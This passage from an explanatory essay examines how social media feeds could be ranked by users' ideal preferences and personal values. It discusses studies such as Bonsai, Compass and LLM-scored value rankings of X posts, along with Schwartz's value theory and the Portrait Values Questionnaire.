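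When Khambatta and colleagues checked their models against the ratings in the training study, the ideal pick scored about 15 points higher than the actual pick on ideal ratings, but only about 4 points lower on actual ratings. People who got the ideal article therefore gave up little that they felt drawn to. A large platform can predict what draws people in far better than these models could, so its users might give up more. Khambatta and colleagues expect better models to produce larger effects, but the losses in clicks and enjoyment could grow along with the gains.

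For half the people in the training study, both models would have picked the same article, even though the researchers had chosen the ten articles because they caused conflicts between actual and ideal preferences. Such conflicts may be rarer in an ordinary feed.

The word "ideally" is also somewhat ambiguous. A mother of small children might say she would ideally read long reports because she wishes she had a free evening, or because she wishes she had different tastes. Her rating would be the same in either case, but only the wish for different tastes is a second-order desire.

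### Interviews about an ideal feed

A platform could ask people to describe the feed they would like instead of inferring their ideals from sliders. A language model can now sort posts to match that description. But *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are bad at writing such descriptions. For example, someone might ask for funny posts without having considered how much sarcasm she can stand. People tend to think they understand something in detail until they have to explain it step by step, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

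Librarians have long treated a reader's first request as provisional and asked further questions. Popowski and colleagues used a language model to question users in the same way, first about what the feed is for, then about which topics belong in it, and then about which qualities make a post welcome or unwelcome. The model also suggests cases the user may not have thought of.

In a test of the interview, 400 people first wrote a description of their ideal feed on their own. They were then randomly assigned either to go through the interview or to revise their description without help, following instructions similar to the interviewer's. The system built feeds of real Bluesky posts from the descriptions, and participants compared the feed from their first attempt with the feed from their second.

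After an interview, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the old one based on their own unaided description, and 23% were neutral. Preferences split almost evenly among those who made a second attempt alone with good instructions, so the interview questions themselves seem to have helped. They helped most where people had at first left out their more specific or unusual preferences.

The interview mostly makes a stated preference more complete. A person could use it to describe in detail the celebrity gossip she wishes she could stop reading. The opening question about the feed's purpose does prompt some reflection on whether her usual reading serves it. But participants judged the result by whether they liked the posts, so the 48% doesn't measure how well the feed matched their second-order desires.

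In *Bonsai* (2025), El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues studied how people used such a feed over several weeks. Their tool turns a user's description into a list of sources and rules for what to include or leave out. A language model scores posts against the rules, and the user decides how much relevance, recency and popularity should count. Users can inspect and edit every step. Annotators who checked a sample of posts from 14 feeds judged that 70% were relevant to the user's instructions and 7% should have been excluded.

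Fifteen Bluesky users, most of them academics, built 36 feeds. Four put a lot of work into their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five made minimal changes and were satisfied. The other six found their first feeds disappointing and either gave up or started again with a different idea. One participant wanted more control but also wanted to go on being lazy. A better interface could ease that conflict but probably not remove it.

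Some participants also found that they didn't like seeing their wishes in writing. One wanted to see less about a political conflict because it was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when the people living through the conflict couldn't ignore it. Another admitted to creating an echo chamber in ordinary feeds all the time, but said "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules". Writing their wishes down may have shown these people what they really thought about their habits. They may equally have been embarrassed by a reasonable wish, in which case a written instruction would be a worse guide to what they want than their scrolling.

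### When people act against their own instructions

People who describe their ideal feed will eventually behave in ways that contradict it, and the platform then has to decide whether to follow the description or the behavior.

In the Princeton tool, instructions always take precedence over behaviour, because likes and reading time have no effect on the feed. One participant was relieved to be able to like or reply to a post without worrying about how that would affect their feed. But this also means the feed can't adapt to behaviour at all, and several participants asked for it to use both instructions and behaviour.

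Facebook combines what users say they want with what it infers from their behaviour. In October 2026 it began letting users describe in plain language what they want to see (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Users can also add or remove topics on a list of interests that Facebook infers from their behaviour. After someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", the app may ask what they liked or disliked. Meta had introduced similar controls on Instagram, starting with short videos in December 2025 (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*).

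Sunil quotes Meta's promise that recommendations will adapt within a session to "what matters to you right now". That describes a stated preference, possibly a passing one. A user who has just finished an infuriating clip and types "more like this" has given a clear instruction with little reflection. Users can also express an ideal preference through the controls, but only if they have already formed one.

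When a user adds an interest, Meta gives the topic extra weight for a limited period, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*. Meta's older "Show More" button similarly raised the ranking score of a video and others like it temporarily, Social Media Today reported. Meta (2022) described the button as direct feedback that joined thousands of other signals, including likes and interactions, which supply billions of examples.

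Suppose Martin tells his platform that he wants more about local housing, and the platform adds a temporary bonus of 2 to the explainer's score. This raises it to 2.48, ahead of the clip at 2.25. Over the next two weeks, he scrolls past most of the housing posts. By then the bonus has shrunk to 1, so a post like the explainer scores 1.48 and comes third, behind the clip and the dog video. Once the bonus has gone, it ranks last of the four posts again, even though Martin never withdrew his instruction. Its score is probably lower than before he gave the instruction, because the platform has recorded him skipping the topic.

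His skipping may not mean that he changed his mind, but a bonus that fades treats it as though he did. A permanent rule has the opposite fault of holding him to the instruction long after the council had voted. Trattner's reader, who spent two weeks reading about her friend's illness, would not want a platform to keep applying a request she made in the first week.

The platform could also go back to users and ask what they want. *Compass* describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that does this while people watch. If someone watches several video game clips in a row and then dislikes one, the extension suggests a new rule to avoid them. When it is unclear whether a video fits one of the user's rules, the extension shows a short question on the screen. It also occasionally summarises what the user has been watching, much as Stray and colleagues proposed in 2021. *Compass* distinguishes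 the "reflective preferences" that emerge this way from preferences a person can state on demand.

The extension also acts on the answers without waiting for the user. It inserts and removes videos, and simulates viewing that fits the user's rules so that YouTube's algorithm learns from it too. Part of the engagement log then records what the software did on the user's behalf.

Fifteen people took part in a ten-day trial. One group had the full extension, and the other could write rules and start the adjustment themselves but got no prompts.

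| Average per participant or feed | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to their rules | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos they wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

One change by one person in a group of seven would give an average of 0.14, so hardly anybody revised their rules unprompted. The two groups found the software about equally easy to use, which suggests that the interruptions weren't a great burden.

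The better feeds are weaker evidence for reflection because the researchers attribute them largely to the simulated viewing. It ran automatically in one group, while people in the other group started it fewer than two times each on average. Prompts also influence what people say they want. A user who accepts a suggestion to avoid video games may have already wanted to, or may have agreed because the question made it sound sensible.

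El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", where a company points to controls that few people use while its feed works as before. Users in the YouTube trial made almost no changes unprompted, even though they had volunteered to try the controls, which suggests how easily this could happen.

### Ideals borrowed or kept for show

A more basic objection is that the ideals themselves may not be worth following. Imagine a woman who saves every serious article she comes across but hardly ever opens one. Each January she clears the list, and she has never regretted skipping any of it. If a survey asked how much she would ideally want to read these articles, she would rate them all 90. A model like the one Khambatta and colleagues built, which predicts ideals partly from what people would save for later, might well recommend more articles of this kind to her.

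She may be lying on the survey to look good, a bias that also affects ordinary stated preferences, or she may sincerely think of herself as a person who reads such things. Even if she is sincere, she seems to have taken the ideal from the people around her, and she acts on it only by saving them.

The training data in the 2023 experiment slightly support the suspicion that people share an idea of respectable reading. Picking an article for each person raised actual ratings by 6.6 points over giving everyone the most popular choice, but raised ideal ratings by only 3.2 points. If everyone had the same ideals, personalising the choice would not raise ideal ratings at all. However, people's ideal ratings of the article with the highest average ideal rating varied nearly as widely as their actual ratings of the article with the highest average actual rating. The smaller gain may only mean that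 ideals were harder to predict.

An ideal can also be worse than the desire it conflicts with. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed Huckleberry Finn in a 1974 essay on conscience and sympathy. Huck has learned from a slave-owning society that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped. He can't bring himself to do it, and he thinks this makes him a bad person. A feed designed to help Huck become the person he wished to be would have encouraged him to turn Jim in. A less dramatic case is a teenager who is ashamed of the music he loves because his friends despise it.

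Part of the reply to the objection that people's ideals come from others is that their desires do too. In the MusicLab experiment, which songs became popular depended heavily on what earlier listeners had downloaded. If coming from other people disqualified a preference, much of what people click on would be disqualified too. Most people got their ideals from parents, teachers and friends, and many have since made those ideals their own.

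Whether a person acts on an ideal when it means giving something up is a better test than where the ideal came from. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most of those who could set time limits gave up minutes they would otherwise have spent on their apps, which is hard to explain if they were only pretending to hold the ideal. The woman with the reading list gives nothing up, because saving an article takes a second and doesn't change her evening. A platform could ask her which of tonight's other posts she would drop to make room for one of the articles. If Martin would drop the attack clip for the explainer and she would drop nothing, their high ratings don't measure the same thing.

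This test fails in Huck's case, because he might have paid a good deal to be rid of his sympathy. A person can sincerely hold a bad ideal. Watson's question of whether the person finds the thing worthwhile on reflection is the right one for such cases, but even that may fail for someone who has only ever heard one answer. Huck's case is a reason not to let ideal ratings override everything else, but a weaker reason to ignore them when the choice is between a housing explainer and an attack clip.

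Regret has to be treated carefully as evidence, because people can't easily regret missing what they never saw. The woman might have loved one of the articles she deleted. The 2023 experiment dealt with this by having people read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen it, and those who hadn't chosen it also felt better off with the ideal pick. A platform can't force anyone to read, but it could occasionally put one saved article at the top of her feed and ask her afterwards whether she was glad of it. If she keeps answering no, the platform should stop putting them there.

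## Personal values and how far they guide behaviour

Shalom Schwartz defines values as "transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" in a person's life. If Martin cares about his neighbours, for example, that should affect which posts he wants to see and how he thinks about taxes or a colleague who loses her job. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) still used this definition when they tested Schwartz's questionnaire in 49 cultural groups.

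A preference ranks options, as when Martin would rather see his friend's post than the attack clip. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable judgement of a particular thing, such as the housing plan or the party behind the clip. A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a kind of situation. Martin's friends expect him to say something kind when one of them writes about her sick father, and he can do so without caring much. One reason *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* gives for building feeds on values is that norms and attitudes tend to belong to particular contexts, whereas general value priorities have predicted behaviour in settings as different as voting and cooperation.

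Almost everyone approves of kindness, success and safety, so knowing that a person values one of them isn't very informative. People differ more in what they would give up for each one. The European Social Survey (2023), which includes a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire, therefore describes people by their priorities, such as whether achievement or justice matters more to them.

### Two churchgoers' feeds and two views of a war

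Ruth and Daniel both ask their platform for more posts from a local church. Ruth wants to keep up the customs she grew up with. Daniel isn't religious but is curious about how people form their beliefs. They have opened the same posts and given them the same ratings, so the platform has identical records of their engagement and stated preferences.

Someone who guessed Ruth's and Daniel's values from the church posts would probably say tradition. According to the European Social Survey, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. That guess is right about Ruth but almost the opposite of what Daniel values. The mistake does no harm while the platform has only church posts to rank. It matters when the platform has to choose between a village harvest supper and a day in a Buddhist monastery, because Ruth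 would probably want the supper and Daniel the monastery.

People who share the same values can still want different news recommendations. Nadia and Tom both value caring for the people close to them, and both are equally committed to the welfare of people everywhere, which Schwartz counts as a separate value. Nadia wants more news about a war because she feels that looking away would abandon its victims, and reading about them prompts her to donate. Tom already donates every month by standing order. He wants almost no war news because an hour of it leaves him too upset to care for his children well.

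Nadia and Tom are both being consistent. They disagree about what reading the news does for anyone, and their circumstances differ. A platform that had only their values to go on, and showed more war news to everyone who prized caring, would please Nadia and disappoint Tom. To infer a person's preferences from their values, the platform also needs information about their beliefs and circumstances. Inferring values from preferences, as in Daniel's case, requires the person's reasons.

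### Nineteen values in a circle

Schwartz's main innovation over earlier psychologists' lists of values was a theory of how values relate to one another. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021), he derives values from three requirements of human life: meeting bodily needs, coordinating with others, and keeping groups alive. Because everyone faces these requirements, he expects people in every culture to recognise the resulting values.

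Some of these goals are easy to pursue together, and others conflict. For example, someone who takes a risky new job gains excitement but loses security. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original theory of ten values drew on answers from 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. The refined theory, based on 6,059 people in ten countries, divides the same circle into 19 values.

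| Part of the circle | Values | Opposite part |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, tolerance, concern for all people, nature, humility | Self-enhancement |
| Conservation | Tradition, following rules, not upsetting others, personal security, security of society, face | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance, resources | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Independent thought, independent action, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |

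"Face" means protecting one's public image, and "resources" means power through wealth. Humility, face and hedonism each lie on the border between two parts, so their place in the table is partly a convention. Schwartz considers all the divisions somewhat arbitrary because he thinks values blend into one another like colours on a colour wheel. The number 19 reflects how finely people can reliably tell the values apart.

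Researchers can also test a prediction based on the circle. If one motive lies behind a behaviour, that behaviour's correlations with the 19 values should form a single wave around the circle. Schwartz's example is religiosity, whose correlation is usually highest with tradition and falls in both directions to its lowest point at hedonism. A different pattern suggests that there are several motives. If many readers of the church's posts were like Daniel, there might be a second peak near independent thought. A platform could then tell that it had two kinds of reader, but it could not tell from this pattern which kind Daniel was.

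### Scoring one person's answers

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures values without mentioning them. Each of its 57 items describes a person in one sentence, for example as someone who finds it important never to annoy anyone. Respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Three items measure each value, and most people finish in four to eight minutes.

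Schwartz chose this indirect method because people may never have put their values into words but can still recognise them in somebody else. Respondents judge how much the described person is like them, rather than how much they are like the person. Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that this keeps attention on the one goal in the description, whereas thinking about oneself first could bring in irrelevant traits. Four of the six answers express some degree of likeness because people tend to find it more acceptable to call a value important than unimportant.

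Suppose Martin's average answer across all 57 items is 4.4. A researcher scores each of his values by averaging the three answers for that value and subtracting 4.4, which is called centring.

| Value | Martin's three answers | Average | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 6, 6, 5 | 5.7 | +1.3 |
| Independent thought | 5, 5, 4 | 4.7 | +0.3 |
| Tradition | 4, 5, 4 | 4.3 | −0.1 |
| Dominance | 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | −2.4 |

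Martin's score for caring is therefore well above his average, and his score for dominance is far below it. A neighbour who also averages 5.7 on caring, but 5.3 across all items, gets only +0.4 for caring. She may care about people as much as Martin does, but she rates nearly everything as important, so caring stands out less.

Centring corrects for people who agree with most statements. It also fits the theory, in which behaviour depends more on trade-offs between values than on the importance of any one value. But it can't distinguish a person who finds everything important from one who just likes to tick high numbers. And because a person's 19 centred scores always add up to zero, one can't rise unless another falls. If Martin became more committed to nature and changed only his answers about it, his centred score for caring would drop slightly.

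Martin ranks caring above dominance, which is also very common. Across the 49 groups, the median of the group averages was +0.79 for caring, the highest of any value, and −1.40 for dominance, the lowest. A platform that assumed every user had this ranking would usually be right, so most of what it could learn about Martin in particular would come from the rest of his profile.

### Can the scores be trusted?

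With three items per value, researchers can check whether a person's answers agree with one another, usually by calculating Cronbach's alpha, which reaches 1 for perfect agreement. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people in 32 language versions and found an average alpha of 0.70 for the 19 values. For three items, that implies a typical correlation of about 0.44 between any two. Humility had the lowest average, 0.47, and reached the modest standard of 0.60 in only four groups. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* found alphas from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for nature. The four broad parts of the circle, which combine many more items, averaged 0.84.

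An alpha of 0.70 is acceptable for comparing large groups but rather low for describing one person. If scores on a value have a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error is about 0.55 points (the square root of 1 − 0.70) on each of Martin's scores and about 0.77 on the difference between two of them. The 3.7-point gap between caring and dominance is nearly five times the margin for a difference, so it is large enough to rely on. The 1.0-point gap between caring and independent thought is only 1.3 times that margin and could well shrink or reverse if he took the test again.

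Agreement between questionnaire items doesn't guarantee that a person's values will be the same years later. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed New Zealand adults for three years and found that people largely kept their positions relative to one another. Values may change more when a person's life changes. Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo (2018) found that new mothers came to give more priority to conservation values, which include security and tradition. A platform could probably rely on one measurement of a user's values for much longer than on last week's clicks, but it would eventually need to ask again.

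The questionnaire's structure is largely consistent across countries. When Schwartz and Cieciuch pooled the groups, all 19 values fell in the predicted order around the circle, though the match was weaker in some individual groups, most clearly in Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same circular structure among 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60.

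People in less developed countries distinguished less sharply between the values of achievement, dominance and resources. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest may matter less where life is harder. Most of their samples were convenience samples, and the average age was under 25 in 19 of the 49 groups.

Country averages are harder to use. If a translated item is slightly easier to agree with in Polish than in Portuguese, Poles will score higher even if they hold the value no more strongly. The data failed the statistical test that would rule this out. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes the same failure in studies of the 21-item version. Researchers can still compare which values rank highest in each country and what those values correlate with. But a platform couldn't conclude from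 the averages that its Polish users care more about tradition than its Brazilian users do.

### Do people act on their values?

Defining values as "guiding principles" implies that they guide behaviour, but a questionnaire can measure values reliably even if people seldom act on them. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) compared the ten original values with common behaviours that express them. Some values were much more strongly related to behaviour than others.

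| Link with behaviour | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

Benevolence, which includes caring, is in the bottom row, although people in most countries rank it first. Bardi and Schwartz attribute this to norms, which weaken the link between the value and behaviour. People who don't value benevolence highly still help their friends because others expect them to.

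Suppose half the people in an office place a high value on caring and half don't. When a colleague falls ill, everyone can see who signs the get-well card. If 95% of the first group and 90% of the second sign, the correlation between this value and signing is only 0.09. The colleague also needs lifts to the hospital, and nobody will notice who fails to offer. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second volunteer, the correlation is 0.41, even though the people and their values are the same.

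*When Guiding Principles Don't Guide* (Elster and Gelfand, 2021) similarly found weaker links between values and behaviour in cultures with strict social norms. On a feed, liking a friend's post about her father may be rather like signing the card, since she will see who liked it, whereas reading it to the end is private. If the norms explanation is right, Martin's reading may be better evidence of caring than his like, though he could also be reading out of curiosity.

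Measurement error may also explain some of the weak correlations between values and behaviour, because random error in a score lowers its correlation with other measures. If a value and a behaviour are both measured with a reliability of 0.70, a true correlation of 0.43 will be measured as about 0.30. In 2003 researchers had only Schwartz's older questionnaires, and the two full-length ones had average reliabilities (alphas) of 0.61 and 0.64.

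Studies usually find weak to moderate links between people's values and their behaviour. *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (Lee, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) shows that the link gets stronger the more important a value is to a person, a pattern that one overall correlation hides. This held even for behaviour that circumstances constrain, such as the share of spending that goes on clothes and shoes. So a person's high score on caring probably predicts their behaviour better than their middling score on tradition. But participants reported both their values and their behaviour, and those who like to think of themselves as generous may exaggerate both.

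Psychologists conventionally call a correlation of 0.1 weak and one of 0.3 moderate. If values and behaviour both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.3 means that someone in the upper half on a value has a 60% chance of being in the upper half on the behaviour. At 0.1 the chance is 53%, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. On these figures, values would predict Martin's next click poorly, and a platform already has better predictors.

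They should do better over a longer period, because the accidents that affect single choices partly cancel out. Suppose a value has a correlation of 0.2 with each of many similar acts, and the acts also have correlations of 0.2 with one another. For the average of *n* acts, the correlation is

0.2 × √*n* / √(1 + 0.2(*n* − 1))

which comes to 0.43 for 50 acts. It can never exceed 0.45, however many acts the researcher includes, because habits, norms and other values also influence all of them. Values are therefore better suited to describing the mix of posts a person chooses over a season than to ranking four posts tonight.

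Attitudes differ from behaviour, since someone can approve of recycling and not do it. Boer and Fischer (2013) pooled studies of values and social attitudes covering 30,357 people in 31 countries. People who put self-transcendence above self-enhancement tended to have more favourable attitudes to fairness, helping others and the environment. Those who put conservation above openness tended to be more religious and more respectful of authority. Attitudes about belonging to one's own group had no consistent link with either pair of values.

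Victoria University of Wellington's *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality?* reports in its summary of the study that the strength of these links also varied between countries. For instance, self-transcendence was more closely tied to attitudes in individualistic countries, and conservation in collectivist ones. A model trained on how values relate to opinions in the United States would need retraining for other countries, even though values form much the same circle there.

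### Values without reasons, and values that follow behaviour

People may hold a value firmly without having thought about why. In *Values as Truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) asked people to analyse their reasons for values such as equality and helpfulness. Participants rated those values differently afterwards, which suggests that their first ratings did not rest on reasons they had already worked out. Analysing reasons no longer had this effect when participants received supporting arguments beforehand.

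This doesn't show that the values were insincere, since few people could give a good argument for loving their children. But it makes people's explanations harder to use as evidence. Liscio and colleagues prioritised the reasons people gave in their Dutch energy survey because they accept the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. On that view, someone who values privacy will think about privacy when it is at stake. But if Maio and Olson are right, some of the reasons people write down may be ones they hadn't considered before.

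In later experiments, Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001) found that people acted more in line with a value after thinking about the reasons for it than after being reminded of it. Tom and Nadia might both behave more consistently if someone asked them why caring matters, whether or not they had an answer ready.

Behaviour can also influence values. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people partly infer what they believe by observing what they do, much as an outsider would. Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014), in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, gave students exercises that included arguing for helping other people. The students came to rate benevolence as more important, and the change lasted at least four weeks. In one experiment, they also became more willing to volunteer.

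Someone who watches clips of political attacks every evening for a year may similarly come to see himself as a fighter for his side and answer the questionnaire accordingly. Nobody has shown this for feeds, and scrolling takes less effort than arguing for a value. But because it is possible, a correlation between Martin's values and his feed wouldn't establish which came first. A platform that ranked posts by his measured values might partly be using values that its own earlier rankings had shaped.

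### Why people like the music they like

In the study closest to recommendation, *The influence of personal values on music taste*, Manolios, Hanjalic and Liem (2019) interviewed 22 people about music using a marketing technique called laddering. The interviewer asks what someone likes about a product, then keeps asking why each answer matters to them until the person has no more answers. A listener might say that she likes slow piano music because it relaxes her, and that being relaxed keeps her healthy.

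In the interviews, people explained their taste in music through 481 of these chains, and 37% of them reached a personal value. Half stopped at a consequence, such as feeling a certain emotion, and 13% stopped at a feature of the music.

Openness to change came up most often, in 15 people's interviews, and tended to go with a liking for varied and complex music. Six people mentioned hedonism, which seems very few given that most people listen to music for pleasure. This may be because the interviewer kept asking "why?" and the researchers classed emotions as consequences, so a person who enjoyed a song had to give a further reason for enjoying it before their chain of answers could count as reaching a value.

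Listeners linked relaxing music to two different values. Some associated it with health and safety, which the researchers classed as conservation. Others associated it with getting more done afterwards, which the researchers classed as self-enhancement. A listener from each group could have the same playlist, but a recommender introducing something unfamiliar might suggest music for sleeping to the first and music for concentrating to the second.

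Manolios and colleagues added two categories, art and social connection, to Schwartz's scheme because some answers didn't fit it well. They also asked people what music they liked rather than what they listened to, because they expected values to influence preferences more than listening. The study therefore can't show how far values affect listening. There were few participants, and most were students or graduates.

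About two-thirds of the 19 people who were asked said they had learned something new about their taste or the reasons for it. The interview may have uncovered existing motives, or it may have led people to construct them on the spot, as Maio and Olson's findings would suggest. An hour's conversation can't separate these possibilities. A follow-up study could try to do so by testing whether the values people named predicted which unfamiliar songs they were still playing a month later.

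### Are values something other than general preferences?

Nadia and Tom get the same score for caring on Schwartz's questionnaire. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, would probably say that the two have different values. They define a value as what a person attends to when making a meaningful choice. Nadia looks for suffering that others are ignoring, while Tom looks for what will leave him able to help the people who depend on him. Both would call this "caring", and using the same word obscures the difference that matters for their feeds.

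Klingefjord and colleagues exclude from their account of values anything a person attends to only as a means to something else or only because of social pressure. They developed the account to help decide how chatbots should behave, and tried it with 500 Americans. A chatbot interviewed each participant about divisive questions, such as how to advise someone considering an abortion, and summarised what the participant thought worth attending to. About 89% felt well represented by the process.

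Descriptions this specific should predict which war stories Tom wants to see much better than a score for caring would. They are also harder to compare between people, and there is no circle showing which of them conflict. People may feel well represented by a description of how they choose because it flatters them, so that feeling doesn't prove the description is accurate. If people often lack reasons for their values, they may also be unsure what they attend to.

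Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences should not be treated as basic, because people often construct them from their values, norms and reasons. A list of preferences leaves out what produced them. An assistant that knew only that Ruth and Daniel preferred church posts would not know why, which is what it would most need to know. They also doubt that one numerical scale can capture everything a person cares about.

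Their doubt rests on a simple argument that philosophers use to show that some options can't be ranked. Martin can't say whether his friend's post or the housing explainer matters more to him. Someone improves the explainer slightly, and he still can't say. If the two posts had been equal, any improvement should have made the explainer matter more. So they weren't equal, and neither mattered more. No pair of scores can represent that, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

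A defender of preferences can reply that a value is just a very general preference. To prize caring is to prefer, other things being equal, whatever involves more of it. On this view a person's values are the weights in a sum,

worth of a post = (importance of caring × how far the post serves it) + (importance of tradition × how far the post serves it) + …

and Ruth and Daniel simply have different weights that happen to agree about church posts. They would disagree about the monastery, so there is a difference in their preferences after all, as long as one looks at enough choices, including hypothetical ones. Posts that Martin can't rank are no obstacle either, if the defender gives up the single sum and accepts that some preferences are incomplete. Liscio and colleagues already model people's value priorities in this way, leaving some pairs of values unranked.

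The reply can explain more cases than its critics tend to allow, but some are harder to explain. Liscio and colleagues point out that one can value a person's leadership skills without wanting those skills for oneself, or wanting anything in particular to happen. People also use their values to criticise what they want. Martin may think his taste for political fights is unkind, and this judgement seems different from just having another, stronger taste. The defender could call the judgement a second-order desire, but would then face Watson's question of why it should have any authority over the taste it criticises.

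The philosophers' dispute matters less for a recommender than it might seem. A platform that accepted the reply could stop using the word "value", but it would still have to find out whether Daniel said yes to the church posts out of curiosity.

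## Reading values in posts and ranking by them

To rank posts for Martin by his values, a platform has to measure value expression, or how much people see a given value in a piece of content. It needs a score for each value in every candidate post. Paid raters are too slow and expensive for that, so researchers use language models instead.

### Nineteen scores for each post

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a method that scores posts on Schwartz's 19 values. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a definition of each value, two posts they had scored themselves, and the new post with its images and links. The model returned a whole number for each value, from 0 (not reflected in the post) to 6 (strongly reflected).

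A post that contradicts a value also gets a 0. A post that mocks people for looking after their parents would have the same caring score as a post about parking. The score also doesn't depend on who wrote the post. The friend's account of nursing her father would score just as high for caring if an insurance company had published it word for word.

The user then gives each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). If *v*ₖ is the post's score on value *k* and *w*ₖ is the user's weight, then

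score = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*₁₉*v*₁₉

Posts with equal scores keep the order they had in the platform's feed. The formula is the same kind of sum as in Martin's engagement ranking, but it uses value scores instead of predicted reactions.

Suppose Martin sets five weights and leaves the other 14 at zero.

| Post | Caring (weight 1) | Concern for all people (0.5) | Security of society (0.25) | Stimulation (−0.25) | Dominance (−0.5) | Score |
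|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's post | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Housing explainer | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Dog video | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Attack clip | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 | −2.25 |

The clip, which ranked first by engagement, now ranks last. It gains one point for concern, because it claims to speak for people the other party has let down, but loses 1.25 for stimulation and 2 for dominance. Without the two negative weights, it would score 1 and rank above the dog video, which would score 0. The clip's cruelty does not lower its score for caring, because contradicting a value counts the same as not mentioning it.

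The explainer has moved from last place to second. If Martin raised the weights on both of its values to 1, it would score 7 and come first.

A weighted sum can't express conditions. Martin might welcome posts about caring from people he knows and find them cloying from strangers, but he has only one weight for caring. The researchers chose the sum because it is easy to interpret and common in the industry. They suggest that people could state more complicated wishes in ordinary language.

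### Picking out the value-ranked feed

The researchers tested whether people could see the effect of such a ranking in their own feeds. In March 2025, 141 American users of X filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), and a browser extension collected posts from their "For You" feeds. For each person, the software ranked up to about 270 posts by one of the values that person had scored highest. Participants then saw the top 20 beside the top 20 in X's own order, without being told which was which, and judged which feed contained more content reflecting that value.

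Participants chose the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Each person had four trials, and 37% got all four right, which only about 6% would do by guessing. Participants recognised nature and caring about 90% of the time each, but recognised the value of not upsetting others only 47% of the time, no better than chance. Perhaps that value is hard to spot because it shows in what a writer leaves out.

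In July 2025, another 250 people set the weights themselves while watching their feed change. Depending on their group, they could adjust between one and five values, or all 19. They then tried to pick out the feed of new posts that followed their weights, and succeeded in 63.4% of trials. The rate was 72.6% for people who had changed one weight and 61.5% for those who had changed more. Changing many weights rather than a few made little further difference.

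These percentages include lucky guesses. If people either recognised the feed or guessed at random, they recognised it in about 52% of trials in the first experiment and 27% in the second.

Participants might also have succeeded by spotting X's familiar feed and choosing the other one. To check this, the researchers gave 69 more people a choice between the value-ranked feed and the same posts in random order. These people chose correctly about 70% of the time, so they must have recognised something about the value ranking itself.

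### Recognising a feed and being glad of it

Neither experiment asked people which feed they would rather use, or whether either feed was worth their time. If the software had ranked posts by how often they mentioned football, most people would have recognised the result, even if they disliked football. The researchers treat recognition as a necessary condition for meaningful control, which users don't have if they can't see any connection between their weights and their feed.

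A feed that closely follows someone's values could still be bad for them. For example, ranking posts by caring might bring together twenty posts about illness and bereavement. Tom, who avoids war news so that he has the strength to look after his children, would recognise such a feed at once and close the app. Martin, by contrast, might be glad to see fewer insults in his feed but be unable to name the value behind the change.

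It is also uncertain whether the weights represent people's values. Among the 47 participants who could adjust all 19 weights, the correlation between a person's weights and PVQ scores averaged 0.39, and it was positive for 94% of them. A correlation of 0.39 means the scores account for about 15% of the variation in the weights. Participants had filled in the PVQ earlier in the same session, which may have raised the correlation, though random error in the PVQ would have lowered it.

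People also had good reasons to set weights that differed from their values. The researchers asked 13 other people, recruited through university mailing lists, to think aloud while using the sliders. One raised the weight on achievement to get more posts about AI. Another cared about nature but lowered its weight because people on Twitter tend to amplify the worst part of any discussion of it. A platform that stored these settings as users' values would record this person as indifferent or hostile to nature.

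### What a correlation of 0.06 means

The researchers also used Kendall's tau to compare the order of posts in the value-ranked feeds with X's order. Kendall's tau is the share of post pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

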